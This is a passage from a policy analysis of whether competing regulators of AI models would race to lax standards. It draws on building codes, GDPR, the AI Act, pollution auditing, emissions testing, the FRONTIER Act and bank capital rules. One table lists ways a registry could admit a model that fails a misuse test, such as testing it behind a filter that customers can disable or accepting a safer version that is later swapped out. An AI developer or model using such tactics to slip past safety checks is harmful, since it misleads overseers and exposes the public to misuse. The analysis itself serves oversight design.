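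None of this shows whether countries responded to one another, as they would in a race, because the reliability study covers only one point in time. A researcher would need to know when each country changed a factor and what its neighbours had done before. The database might help, but according to the Joint Research Centre's *Eurocodes Nationally Determined Parameters (NDPs) Database*, only officials, standards bodies and the committees that write the Eurocodes may use it. Outsiders can buy the national annexes and compare them by hand, but they cannot read countries' explanations for their departures unless the annex repeats them. The data also contain some apparent mistakes. One country reported that a bridge deck need only withstand a hundredth of the recommended force from a ship's impact, and Sousa and colleagues suggested checking whether this was an error.

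A new edition of the Eurocodes offers a better opportunity because countries will publish their annexes at different times, so researchers could see whether later countries move towards the laxer choices of earlier ones. Engineers Ireland reports that countries have to adopt the new edition, with new annexes, from 30 March 2026, and that Ireland expects to do so early in 2027. Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* lists a reduction in national parameters among the main changes.

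### Deviations in other European standards

Most other European standards allow much less national choice. CEN, which publishes the Eurocodes, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical equipment, require their national members to publish each European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This rule has two main exceptions.

A *special national condition* is a characteristic or practice that a country cannot change even over a long period, such as its climate or the way its electricity supply is earthed. The standard lists the condition in an annex, and a different requirement is then binding in that country.

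An *A-deviation* covers a conflict between a standard and a national law that the country's standards body cannot change. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, had A-deviations in an earlier standard for computer equipment because their laws banned switches containing mercury. An annex to the standard lists the deviation and cites the law behind it, so manufacturers in any country can see what is different.

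These exceptions have no floor or ceiling, so an A-deviation can in principle be laxer or stricter than the standard. But the standards body has to justify each exception with a physical fact or an existing law, which is much harder to produce than a preference for a "specific level of protection". A legislature could still pass a lax law to attract manufacturers, but the law would be public.

EU product law limits A-deviations further. In the Commission's view, a member state cannot use an A-deviation to exclude goods that meet a standard supporting an EU product law. To exclude them, it has to show under that law's safeguard procedure that the goods are unsafe. Switzerland is outside the EU and can apply its deviation until it removes it.

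### The age of digital consent

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a simpler example where the lax choices are obvious. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's personal data, Article 8 requires a parent's permission if the child is under 16. Each country may lower that age by law, but not below 13. In the terms used for registries, 16 is both the default and the ceiling, and 13 is the floor.

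At the start of 2025 the 27 member states had chosen as follows:

| Age | Number of countries | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |
| 15 | 5 | Czechia, Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia |
| 14 | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy, Lithuania, Spain |
| 13 | 7 | Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Sweden |

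Two-thirds of the countries had lowered the age from the default of 16, but only about a quarter had lowered it to the floor. More countries were at 16 than at any other age, possibly in part because a country that passes no law on the subject stays there. This fits the earlier suggestion that registries would cluster at a default rather than at the floor.

The changes since the law took effect in 2018 don't look like a race to the lowest age either. Slovenia lowered its age from 16 to 15 in 2023, but Denmark raised its own from 13 to 15 in 2024, and Spain's government has proposed going from 14 to 16. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta and TikTok, so it had more reason than any other country to please them. Its government proposed 13 in 2018, but parliament chose 16.

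Ireland probably risked little by being strict. The EU's data protection authorities advise that a service may have to follow the age limit of each country where it is offered, not just the one where it has its headquarters. A company that moved from Dublin to Brussels would still have to ask Irish parents for permission. The rule also burdens companies less than a failed safety test would, especially as children can enter a false date of birth. The consent age is therefore good evidence that countries will not necessarily all choose the lowest limit allowed when companies cannot avoid a stricter one by moving, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies could.

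### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act relies on technical standards for much of its detail. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

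Those standards are late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when one on quality management did. That month, the two bodies also adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Partly because of the delay, the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

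The planned standards have no equivalent of a Eurocode's national annex, so a country won't be able to publish its own accuracy threshold for hiring software. The Act gives companies more discretion than it gives governments. Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after a provider's precautions be "acceptable", and that the provider test the system against thresholds suited to its purpose. Unless the standards supply numbers, two companies could choose quite different thresholds for the same kind of software and both claim to comply. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the company also assesses its own compliance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves their developers a similar choice.

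The Act gives countries their clearest choice over live biometric identification by police. Article 5 bans it unless a country passes a law to allow it, so the default is the strictest setting, as it is for digital consent. Such a law may allow it only for searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start before getting approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours.

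The government also has to send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. A country therefore must pass a law and report it to loosen this setting, which is more than the Eurocodes require. Governments may still copy each other, perhaps after a terrorist attack, but they do not compete to attract police forces. Any convergence on the laxest option would more likely come from shared fears or evidence than from competition.

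Worker protection is more exposed to competition between countries. The Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and countries may protect workers further, as Germany does by giving works councils a say over technology that can monitor staff. An employer could in theory avoid stricter rules by moving jobs to a country that offers only the Act's minimum. Few are likely to do so over AI rules alone, since wages and skills matter much more in deciding where to employ people. The minimum would still protect workers in any jobs that did move.

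### Why buildings may resist a race when models do not

Developers can play one registry off against another only if they can move and keep their customers, which the developer of an office building cannot do. An office in Copenhagen has to follow Danish rules. To use Lithuania's factors, the developer would have to build in Lithuania, where the intended tenants do not work. The engineers can come from anywhere, but they have to use the Danish annex.

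Governments also have little to gain from lax safety factors and a lot to lose. No ministry collects a fee for the use of its national annex. If a concert hall collapses, most of the victims and the voters who will blame the government live in the country that chose the factors. Builders may still press for cheaper designs, which could explain why so many steel columns fall below the recommended level. But that pressure comes from inside the country and would exist even if no other country had an annex.

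A registry for AI models might have none of these protections, so the Eurocodes' good reliability record is weak evidence that allowing national choice on a misuse cap would be safe.

A central standard could copy one of the protections by applying the cap of the country where the user is, just as a building is subject to the annex of the country where it stands. This would make registering in a lax country less attractive, as port inspection does for ships. Harm could still cross borders, because somebody could use a model in a country with a lax cap to design a pathogen that later spread to stricter countries. National choice is much easier to defend for uses of AI tied to a place, such as a police force's cameras, and those are broadly the uses for which the AI Act allows it.

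A company can't move a data centre once it has built one, but it can choose among many countries beforehand, and governments compete hard for the investment. If thieves copied a powerful model from a poorly guarded site, they could use it anywhere. A standard for physical security at data centres would need a firm minimum for the same reasons as the misuse cap, even though the buildings can't move.

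## How a race can continue under an unchanged standard

A firm minimum limits the settings that registries publish, but developers care about the tests and penalties they actually face. A registry can keep its misuse cap at 1% and still admit more dangerous models by testing them less rigorously. *Effective strictness* is how demanding a standard is in practice, given its testing, exemptions and enforcement. In a *concealed race*, registries loosen their effective strictness in response to one another while keeping their published settings within the limits.

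A race can be concealed without anyone lying. A registry that leaves three inspectors' jobs vacant has loosened its standard in practice without changing the text. This is part of a race if the registry leaves the jobs vacant to keep up with a rival that inspects less.

### Six ways to loosen an unchanged rule

Suppose customers can get dangerous help from a model on 30 of the 1,000 prompts in the misuse test. That is a failure rate of 3%, and no registry may set its cap above 2%, so the model should stay off every list. A registry with a published cap of 1% could still let it onto the market in any of these ways:

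| What the registry loosens | What it does | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Counts only the first answer to each prompt, although customers can ask again | It helps on 8 prompts at the first attempt, scores 0.8% and passes |
| Who it covers | Treats the model as a minor update of one already on the list | It skips the test |
| Exemptions | Waives the cap for models sold only to businesses | It joins the list despite scoring 3% |
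| Test conditions | Tests the model behind a filter that customers can switch off | The filter blocks 22 of the 30 answers, so it scores 0.8% and passes |
| Inspection effort | Tests a model on admission but never again | The developer submits a safer version and later replaces it with this one |
| Penalties | Discovers the 3% rate but only sends a warning letter | It stays on sale |

The central standard already fixes the prompts and the grading. It could also fix the number of answers and the use of filters, but it would be hard to think of everything. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose another model gives dangerous help 1.2% of the time on every prompt, so it ought to fail a 1% cap. Because its answers vary from run to run, it has about a 35% chance of passing by giving no more than 10 dangerous answers out of 1,000. If the registry lets the developer take the test three times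 and keep the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 72%.

Deterrence depends on both penalties and inspections, because a developer will weigh the size of a fine against the chance of paying it. A $1 million fine with a 1 in 10 chance of detection costs $100,000 on average. A registry could reduce that to $50,000 by halving either the fine or its inspections. Journalists would probably notice the smaller fine but not the reduced inspections.

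### The two registries with concealment

In the registry model, the two registries ended up at 5.5 and 5 under a floor of 5, but only because each applied the setting it published. Now suppose a registry can publish 5 and apply a laxer setting, with a penalty of c for each point of difference. The penalty might include the risk of a scandal or of losing the right to run a registry. Developers know how strict each registry really is, so s₁ and s₂ now stand for effective strictness.

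Registry 2 publishes 5 and chooses s₂ to make this total as small as possible:

½(s₂ − 4)² + ½(s₂ − (s₁ − 2))² + c(5 − s₂)

The first two terms are its old aims, with equal weights: to be at its own preferred score of 4, and to be 2 points laxer than its rival. The last term is the cost of concealment. Its best response is now:

s₂ = 1 + 0.5s₁ + 0.5c

Each extra unit of cost therefore makes registry 2 half a point stricter, until its score reaches 5 and it has nothing left to conceal. Registry 1 can conceal on the same terms but has less reason to, because it prefers a stricter score.

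If concealment carries no penalty, the floor has no effect and the registries return to scores of 4.67 and 3.33. If c is 1, registry 2 applies a score of 4, and registry 1 responds with 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which meets the floor without concealment.

| Cost of concealment (c) | Registry 1's effective strictness | Registry 2's effective strictness | How far registry 2 is below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
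| 0 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 or more | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |

At 5.5 and 5, registry 2 is 1 point stricter than it would like to be for its own sake and 1.5 points stricter than it would like to be to attract developers. Loosening slightly from there gains it 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 per point. Registry 2 will therefore conceal if c, its loss per point from concealing, is below 2.5, and apply the floor if c is above 2.5. The same floor can have no effect or work perfectly, depending on c.

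Registries have more reason to evade a higher floor. With a floor of 6, concealment would have to cost 4 per point before registry 2 applied the rule honestly. If the cost stayed at 1, raising the floor from 5 to 6 would increase effective strictness only to 5.67 for registry 1 and 4.33 for registry 2, and registry 1 would begin to conceal as well. Raising the floor again to 7 would change only the published scores. Keeping the floor at 5 and increasing the cost of concealment to 2.5 would raise registry 2's effective strictness much more, from 4 to 5.

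Concealment may also be harder for some registries than for others. Suppose a persistent local press prevents registry 1 from concealing anything, while registry 2 can conceal without difficulty. Both publish 5, but registry 2 applies 3.5. The floor then binds only registry 1, which was less inclined to be lax.

### Whether American states compete through enforcement

American pollution law gives states a chance to do what registry 2 does. The federal government sets minimum standards, but state agencies do most of the inspecting and punishing, so a state has a lot of freedom in how hard it looks for violations. According to Konisky, state agencies carried out 96% of inspections and 88% of punitive actions under the Clean Water Act in 2003.

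Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. A companion paper by Konisky explains the measures of enforcement. One divides a state's inspections by the number of facilities it regulates, which is sometimes an estimate. Another divides enforcement actions, from notices of violation to fines, by the same number. The companion paper compares each state with others in its economic region, giving more weight to populous states, and adjusts for differences such as unemployment and the governor's party. Like Fredriksson and colleagues, Konisky uses the other states' characteristics, such as population, to isolate those states' influence.

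States clearly responded to each other. *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, Konisky's 2006 doctoral thesis, reports that competition led some states to weaken their enforcement and others to strengthen it. In a race to the laxest setting, strict states should ease off to match lax rivals while lax states ignore strict ones, but Konisky did not find that pattern. It is hard to explain why some states strengthened enforcement if firms simply go wherever inspectors are fewest. Still, in a survey of senior state environmental officials, almost half thought that enforcement was an important factor in where industry built new facilities.

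Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, did find the one-sided pattern in their 35-year study of air and surface mining enforcement, and the mining result was stronger under Republican presidents. That would fit the registry model if those administrations supervised states less closely and so made leniency less risky, though other explanations are possible. The studies cover different programmes and periods, so both could be right. Woods's earlier work on mine safety also found a one-sided response, which suggests mining may be more prone to a race than other industries.

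Counts of inspections and fines are an imperfect measure of strictness, because a state may issue fewer fines when its factories start to obey the law. States can also enforce a rule selectively for reasons other than competing for industry. Hutchinson and Kennedy (2013) study how governments might treat a polluter differently depending on how close it is to a border, since the wind may carry its pollution across. An AI registry could similarly be less careful with models that developers sell abroad than with those its own residents use.

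### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

Registries may leave much of the testing to private verifiers, and the firms that hire those verifiers want to pass. The Indian state of Gujarat has had such a system for industrial pollution since 1996. Factories with high pollution potential hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator.

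The rules looked sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. The regulator also punished factories when it had evidence against them. In the year before the study began, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study.

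*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

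Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on soot and dust, but independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the checks found 19% in that range. Factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

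Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old incentives were a bigger problem than a shortage of honest auditors. Factories also responded to the more accurate reports by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

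The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Repeat measurements help less if a factory can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and a higher fee may achieve nothing if nobody checks the work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Even with all the reforms, auditors reported too many factories as just below the limit.

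### What competition adds

The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors will please the firms that pay them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines that effect using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most stations also repair cars and want drivers to come back. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

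New York fixes the price of an emissions test, so stations can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that ought to fail. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Only 7% of cars fail, so this rise amounts to about 1 in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The result held after Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the surrounding area, in case dense neighbourhoods simply had cleaner cars. They also looked at stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of a city government or a telephone company, and so have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby.

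The strongest support for the registry model comes from a change in how easily mechanics could cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, but this also leaves several indicators unset until the car has been driven many miles. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two unset indicators, but newer cars were allowed only one. In a University of California study that Bennett and colleagues cite, half of the faulty cars could pass fraudulently after a reset when the rule allowed two unset indicators. Lowering the limit to one halved that opportunity.

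An additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency, so the stricter indicator rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, competition had less effect where cheating was harder, as the model predicts when c rises.

New stations responded to competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones. If AI verification becomes a business, its first firms will all be new and will need clients. Each firm will also depend on very few clients. An average New York station carried out roughly 600 tests a year, so losing one driver made little difference to its income. A verifier with four large AI developers as clients might lose a quarter of its income if one left.

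Competition does not always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. An AI verifier might keep its clients by becoming the recognised expert on biological weapons. Its staff may also feel worse about approving a model that could help somebody make a pathogen than a mechanic feels about passing a car with a smoky exhaust. That feeling would help most if the danger were obvious to the tester.

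### AI verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to determine whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

Several provisions in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would discourage leniency. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and federal rules would require it to disclose its sources of funding. An annual auditor and the developer it checks could not have a financial interest in each other. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had already identified the weakness and recommended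 adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. That exception would give verifiers a good reason to report the weaknesses they find.

According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, verifiers could also inspect a developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

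The threat of losing a licence deters poor verification only if somebody discovers it. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' measurements within days, but a dangerous AI model may cause no visible harm for years, even if its verifier barely looked at it. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $50 million and a lenient assessment carries a 1% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $500,000, which could easily be less than the fee from one large client.

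The bill also leaves out the parts of the Gujarat reform that most directly changed who the auditor had to please. Developers would choose their own verifiers, and the licensing provisions do not set a common fee or require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. The provisions do give the Commerce official broad power to write rules on conflicts of interest and oversight, which the official might be able to use to require repeat tests. Random assignment looks harder to reconcile with a bill that directs each developer to retain a verifier, and there may be too few qualified verifiers for it to work well at first.

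Broadband Breakfast reports that the November revision would leave more protective state laws in force. If Congress passes it, states could fill some of these gaps, for example by assigning auditors themselves or paying for a second test. The revision's full text has not been published, and it could also change the rules for verifiers.

The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 leave developers the same choice, but they might be more useful alongside federal verification than alone. If an Illinois auditor found a serious weakness that a federal verifier had missed, the verifier could lose its licence. A developer could avoid this risk by hiring the same firm for both jobs, if the law allowed it.

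Some companies will have outside auditors much sooner. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An early start may still be worthwhile, because auditors need time to learn how AI companies work. But if the companies can pick any auditor they like, the accord repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and this time the government has no licence to withdraw.

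### When leniency is sensible

Officials who apply a rule leniently may be correcting its mistakes. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 14 of the 1,000 prompts, but six of those answers now appear in ordinary textbooks. A registry with a 1% cap might ignore the six, score the model at 0.8% and admit it. This may be wiser than rejecting a useful model while a central committee spends a year replacing the prompts. Bank supervisors make similar judgments when they decide how strictly to apply capital rules.

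A shortage of staff is another good reason for leniency. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the pollution limit, which probably did more for public health than punishing small violations just as harshly. An AI registry with five inspectors would also do better to focus on the models most capable of causing a disaster.

All of this can be done openly. New York lets a driver keep a failing car on the road for another year after spending $450 on repairs. The exemption is lenient, but it is in the rules, every station has to follow it, and voters can object to it. A registry that ignored the six textbook answers could also publish its reasons and apply them to every developer. If it ignored the answers only for a developer threatening to leave, adaptation would be a poor explanation. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which happened, especially if the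 registry keeps its test results private.

Even a genuine concealed race may do less harm than an open one. In the registry model with a floor of 5, any concealment cost above zero leaves both registries stricter than they would be in an open race. Real registries would also struggle to advertise secret leniency. A developer can read about a 2% cap on a website, but might have to hire a former official to learn that a 1% cap has generous exemptions.

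The drawback is that people rely on the published number. A hospital choosing between two models might avoid one from a registry with a 2% cap, but it gets no warning if the registry publishes 1% and admits models at 3%. For the misuse cap, this loss of information matters more to legislators than to customers, because most of the people at risk never chose the model and couldn't protect themselves anyway. Legislators who see several registries raise their caps to 2% can tighten the limit, but if every registry still publishes 1%, they may not realise anything has changed until a model helps somebody carry out an attack.

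## What bank capital rules show about discretion within limits

Bank regulators have shared a common international standard since 1988. It leaves some choices to national authorities and, since 2007, has left others to banks. Banks report their loans and losses in enough detail for researchers to check what the published numbers are based on, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### How a capital requirement works

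Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest belongs to its owners and is called *capital*. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans, €92 million of borrowed money and €8 million of capital. If its customers fail to repay €5 million, the owners lose most of their capital but the depositors lose nothing. If the customers fail to repay €10 million, the bank can no longer pay back everything it owes.

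Regulators therefore set a minimum *capital ratio*, which compares a bank's capital with its loans and other assets. Some assets are riskier than others, so regulators first multiply the value of each by a *risk weight*. Suppose a bank has €50 million of government bonds with a weight of 0% and €100 million of business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 million, so if it has €9 million of capital, its ratio is 9%. If regulators cut the weight on business loans to 75%, the ratio would rise to 12%, even though the bank would have the same capital and assets.

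Banks prefer low capital requirements because borrowing is usually cheaper than capital. A bank that makes €1 million a year on €10 million of capital earns its owners 10%. If it replaces half of that capital with borrowing at 3%, its profit falls to €850,000, but its owners earn 17% on their remaining €5 million. Lenders accept low interest partly because they expect the government to protect them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021) that deposit insurance and expected bailouts encourage banks to take more risk and borrow more than is good for society.

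Governments have their own reasons to go along with this. Lower requirements help a country's banks lend more and compete with foreign ones, and other countries may bear part of the damage if a bank fails. *Rules and discretion(s) in prudential regulation and supervision* (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019) reports that the EU wanted common banking rules around 2000 partly to avoid a "race to the bottom" between national legislators.

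### Options written into the law

The EU adopted Basel II, the second version of the international standard, in 2006 and gave national authorities 152 options in applying it. Some of these let a country relax a rule for all its banks. For example, a country could decide that a borrower was in default after anywhere from 90 days of missed payments, the strictest choice, to 180 days, the most lenient. Other options let a supervisor relax a rule for one bank at a time, such as by giving government-guaranteed loans a risk weight of zero.

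Maddaloni and Scopelliti built one indicator for each group of options, counting those a country used and giving less important ones half weight. They then looked at which banks needed public support (new capital, guarantees or emergency funding) between February 2008 and December 2010. The main analysis covers 14 countries and excludes small banks.

Each additional point on the two indicators combined was associated with a 0.44 percentage point higher chance that a bank needed support. The strictest and laxest countries were 22 points apart, which corresponds to a difference of almost 10 percentage points in that chance. This is large compared with the average chance of 16%.

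The options may not have caused it, though. Maddaloni and Scopelliti acknowledge that countries often chose options that matched their existing rules, so a country with a high score may have had riskier banks for reasons that predated those choices. They also found no clear link between the score and injections of new capital when they looked at those injections alone. The study doesn't examine whether countries relaxed their rules because others had. At most, it shows that lax choices made banks more fragile, which could happen without a race to the bottom.

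It also offers some evidence on whether exemptions should be blanket or case by case. Each point of relaxation for all banks was associated with a 1.26 percentage point higher chance of support, compared with 0.49 for each point of case-by-case relaxation, though both estimates are imprecise. One possible reason is that a bank that has to ask for an exemption will behave more prudently to get it, but case-by-case decisions also invite lobbying. The results for lending favour the first argument, because lending linked to case-by-case options was associated with fewer rescues and lending linked to blanket options with more. But income from sources other than interest, such as trading, was associated with more rescues under both. An AI registry might grant exemptions more carefully if it had to consider each model separately, but the banking evidence is too mixed to rely on.

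The EU's 2013 bank capital rules included about 150 options, and the eleven post-communist members used them more strictly than the other members did. Maddaloni and Scopelliti's sample included none of these eleven countries, so the two findings do not conflict.

The reason was that foreign groups owned many of the banks in these countries. In a crisis, a parent bank in Vienna or Milan might take money out of its Romanian subsidiary to save itself and leave Romania with a failing bank. The eastern members therefore used their options to keep capital and easily sold assets inside the local subsidiaries. But a banking group that can't move spare money between countries needs more of it in total.

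Their choice makes sense because lax rules would have mostly helped the foreign parent banks, while local depositors and taxpayers would have borne much of the loss if a subsidiary failed. A country that uses AI models but has few developers of its own would be in a similar position and might well choose the strict end of a range.

A government may request an option because of some local peculiarity, but once the option is in EU law, every member can use it. The 2013 rules, for example, let any member country take ten years to phase in a deduction from capital for certain tax assets, although the international agreement allowed only five. An AI standard could instead limit an option to jurisdictions that showed they needed it, much as European electrical standards list special national conditions country by country.

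The European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and has since tried to make these choices more uniform. It issued rules for large banks in 2016 and guidance for smaller ones in 2017, as Maddaloni and Scopelliti describe in a summary of their research, *Prudential regulation, national differences and banking stability*. But it could not decide some 45 options that belonged to national governments.

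### The 2011 capital exercise

In October 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, suddenly raised the minimum capital ratio for 61 banks from 5% to 9% and gave them until June 2012 to reach it. It had selected banks in each country in order of size until they made up at least half of the national banking sector. The agency recommended that the banks issue shares, keep more of their profits and cut bonuses. But national supervisors approved each bank's plan, and the agency did not specify what would happen to a bank that used other methods.

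There were other methods because the ratio has three parts:

capital ratio = (equity − deductions) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Equity is what the bank's accounts show as belonging to its owners. The deductions remove items that may be worth little in a crisis. One is goodwill, the amount a bank paid for another company above the value of its identifiable assets. Another is expected future tax savings, which the bank usually receives only if it makes a profit. A bank can therefore raise its ratio by adding equity, cutting its risk-weighted assets or reducing its deductions.

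Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, compared 48 of the banks in the exercise with 143 European banks outside it.

| Average change from 2010 to 2012 | Banks in the exercise | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | +6.1% | +16.4% |
| Deductions | −23.1% | +12.5% |
| Capital that counts towards the ratio | +16.2% | +16.5% |

Both groups reported about the same growth in capital, but the banks under pressure added much less equity. Their average capital ratio rose by 2.02 percentage points, to 11.88%. Smaller deductions accounted for 0.80 points of the rise, and new equity and lower risk-weighted assets for about 0.6 points each. These banks were on average about 18 times larger than the others, which could have distorted the comparison, but comparing more closely matched banks gave similar results.

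In a 2021 version of the study, Gropp and colleagues show how this worked at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo:

| Billions of euros | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Deductions | 28.4 | 16.4 |
| Capital that counts towards the ratio | 26.2 | 33.5 |

The bank's equity fell by €4.7 billion, yet the capital it could count rose by €7.3 billion.

Part of the increase came from an Italian decree on the tax treatment of goodwill. Suppose a bank writes down its goodwill by €1,000 and can deduct the loss from profit taxed at 20%. Its deductions from capital fall by €1,000, but its profit after tax falls by only €800, so it can count another €200 of capital. Intesa reported that the change in the treatment of goodwill added about half a percentage point to its ratio. Italy issued the decree in July 2011, three months before the exercise was announced, so it can't have been a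 response. But a second decree, in December, turned some expected tax savings into credits that the government guaranteed, which further reduced deductions from capital.

Gropp and colleagues call these changes "inflation" of capital, which seems a little harsh for some of them. Italy and Portugal also supported banks by underwriting securities that counted as capital without being equity. Money from those securities could absorb losses, even if it put taxpayers at risk. And a guaranteed tax credit is worth more in a crisis than a tax saving that depends on future profits.

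Even so, the exercise does not seem to have made the banks safer. The price of insurance against their default did not fall relative to the price for other banks, though only 11 banks in the comparison group had such prices. The banks that had started with the least capital, which had also reduced their deductions the most, moved closer to insolvency by an accounting measure.

The reductions varied widely by country. As a share of bank equity, they were about 25 percentage points larger in Italy than in most other countries and 48 points larger in Portugal. Outside those two countries, the average effect was small and uncertain, but weakly capitalised banks still reduced their deductions more than similar banks outside the exercise.

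National supervisors could have refused plans that relied on such methods. The reductions were larger where supervisors had broader powers and where banks expected to tighten their lending. Gropp and colleagues conclude that national authorities probably feared a shortage of credit. They found no sign that authorities were protecting their country's largest bank or waiting for an election to pass. The study covers only 18 countries, too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

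The decrees were public, and Deutsche Bank's annual report attributed the rise in its capital mainly to smaller deductions. But anyone who checked only whether a bank had reached 9% would not have seen how it did so.

The result resembles that of the registry model when concealment is easy. A higher floor gave banks and supervisors more reason to evade it, and the banks furthest below the floor did so most. But there is no sign that supervisors responded to one another. If Portugal relaxed its treatment of banks because it feared a recession at home, it lowered effective strictness without joining a race to the bottom.

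### When banks estimate their own risks

Under the original standard, a loan to a very safe company usually had the same risk weight as a loan to a risky one. Banks could therefore earn more interest on the risky company's loan without needing more capital. Basel II let large banks replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own estimates. Each of these banks uses its own model to predict how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and a formula that is the same for all of them turns that prediction into a risk weight.

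Supervisors had to approve every model. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then check the model's predictions against actual defaults every year. Supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others for which it made estimates that did not affect the requirements.

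Behn and colleagues used this delay to test whether banks reported lower risks when they gained from doing so. They looked at companies that had borrowed from more than one bank. Suppose a machine maker has a loan from one bank whose estimate affects that bank's capital requirement, and another from a bank whose estimate does not yet count. Both banks are predicting the same event, the machine maker's default in the coming year, so their estimates should be similar. But banks reported chances of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate counted. For a typical borrower, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

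The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates that followed. If banks had used the actual rates, their capital requirement for loans covered by approved models would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Estimates that did not affect capital requirements showed no such bias. Banks also charged higher interest on loans covered by approved models, which suggests that they understood the risk better than their reports implied.

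Behn and colleagues found that the problem was worst among loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing customers did not suddenly fall when a supervisor approved a model, and the paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. This pattern fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer might leave out a worrying rumour about a customer, and a supervisor could not easily tell. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

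Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted their own models, because the systems were expensive. These were the largest banks, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. Smaller banks lost business to competitors that needed less capital for similar loans. That put banks under pressure to match each other's low estimates, though the study doesn't test whether they did.

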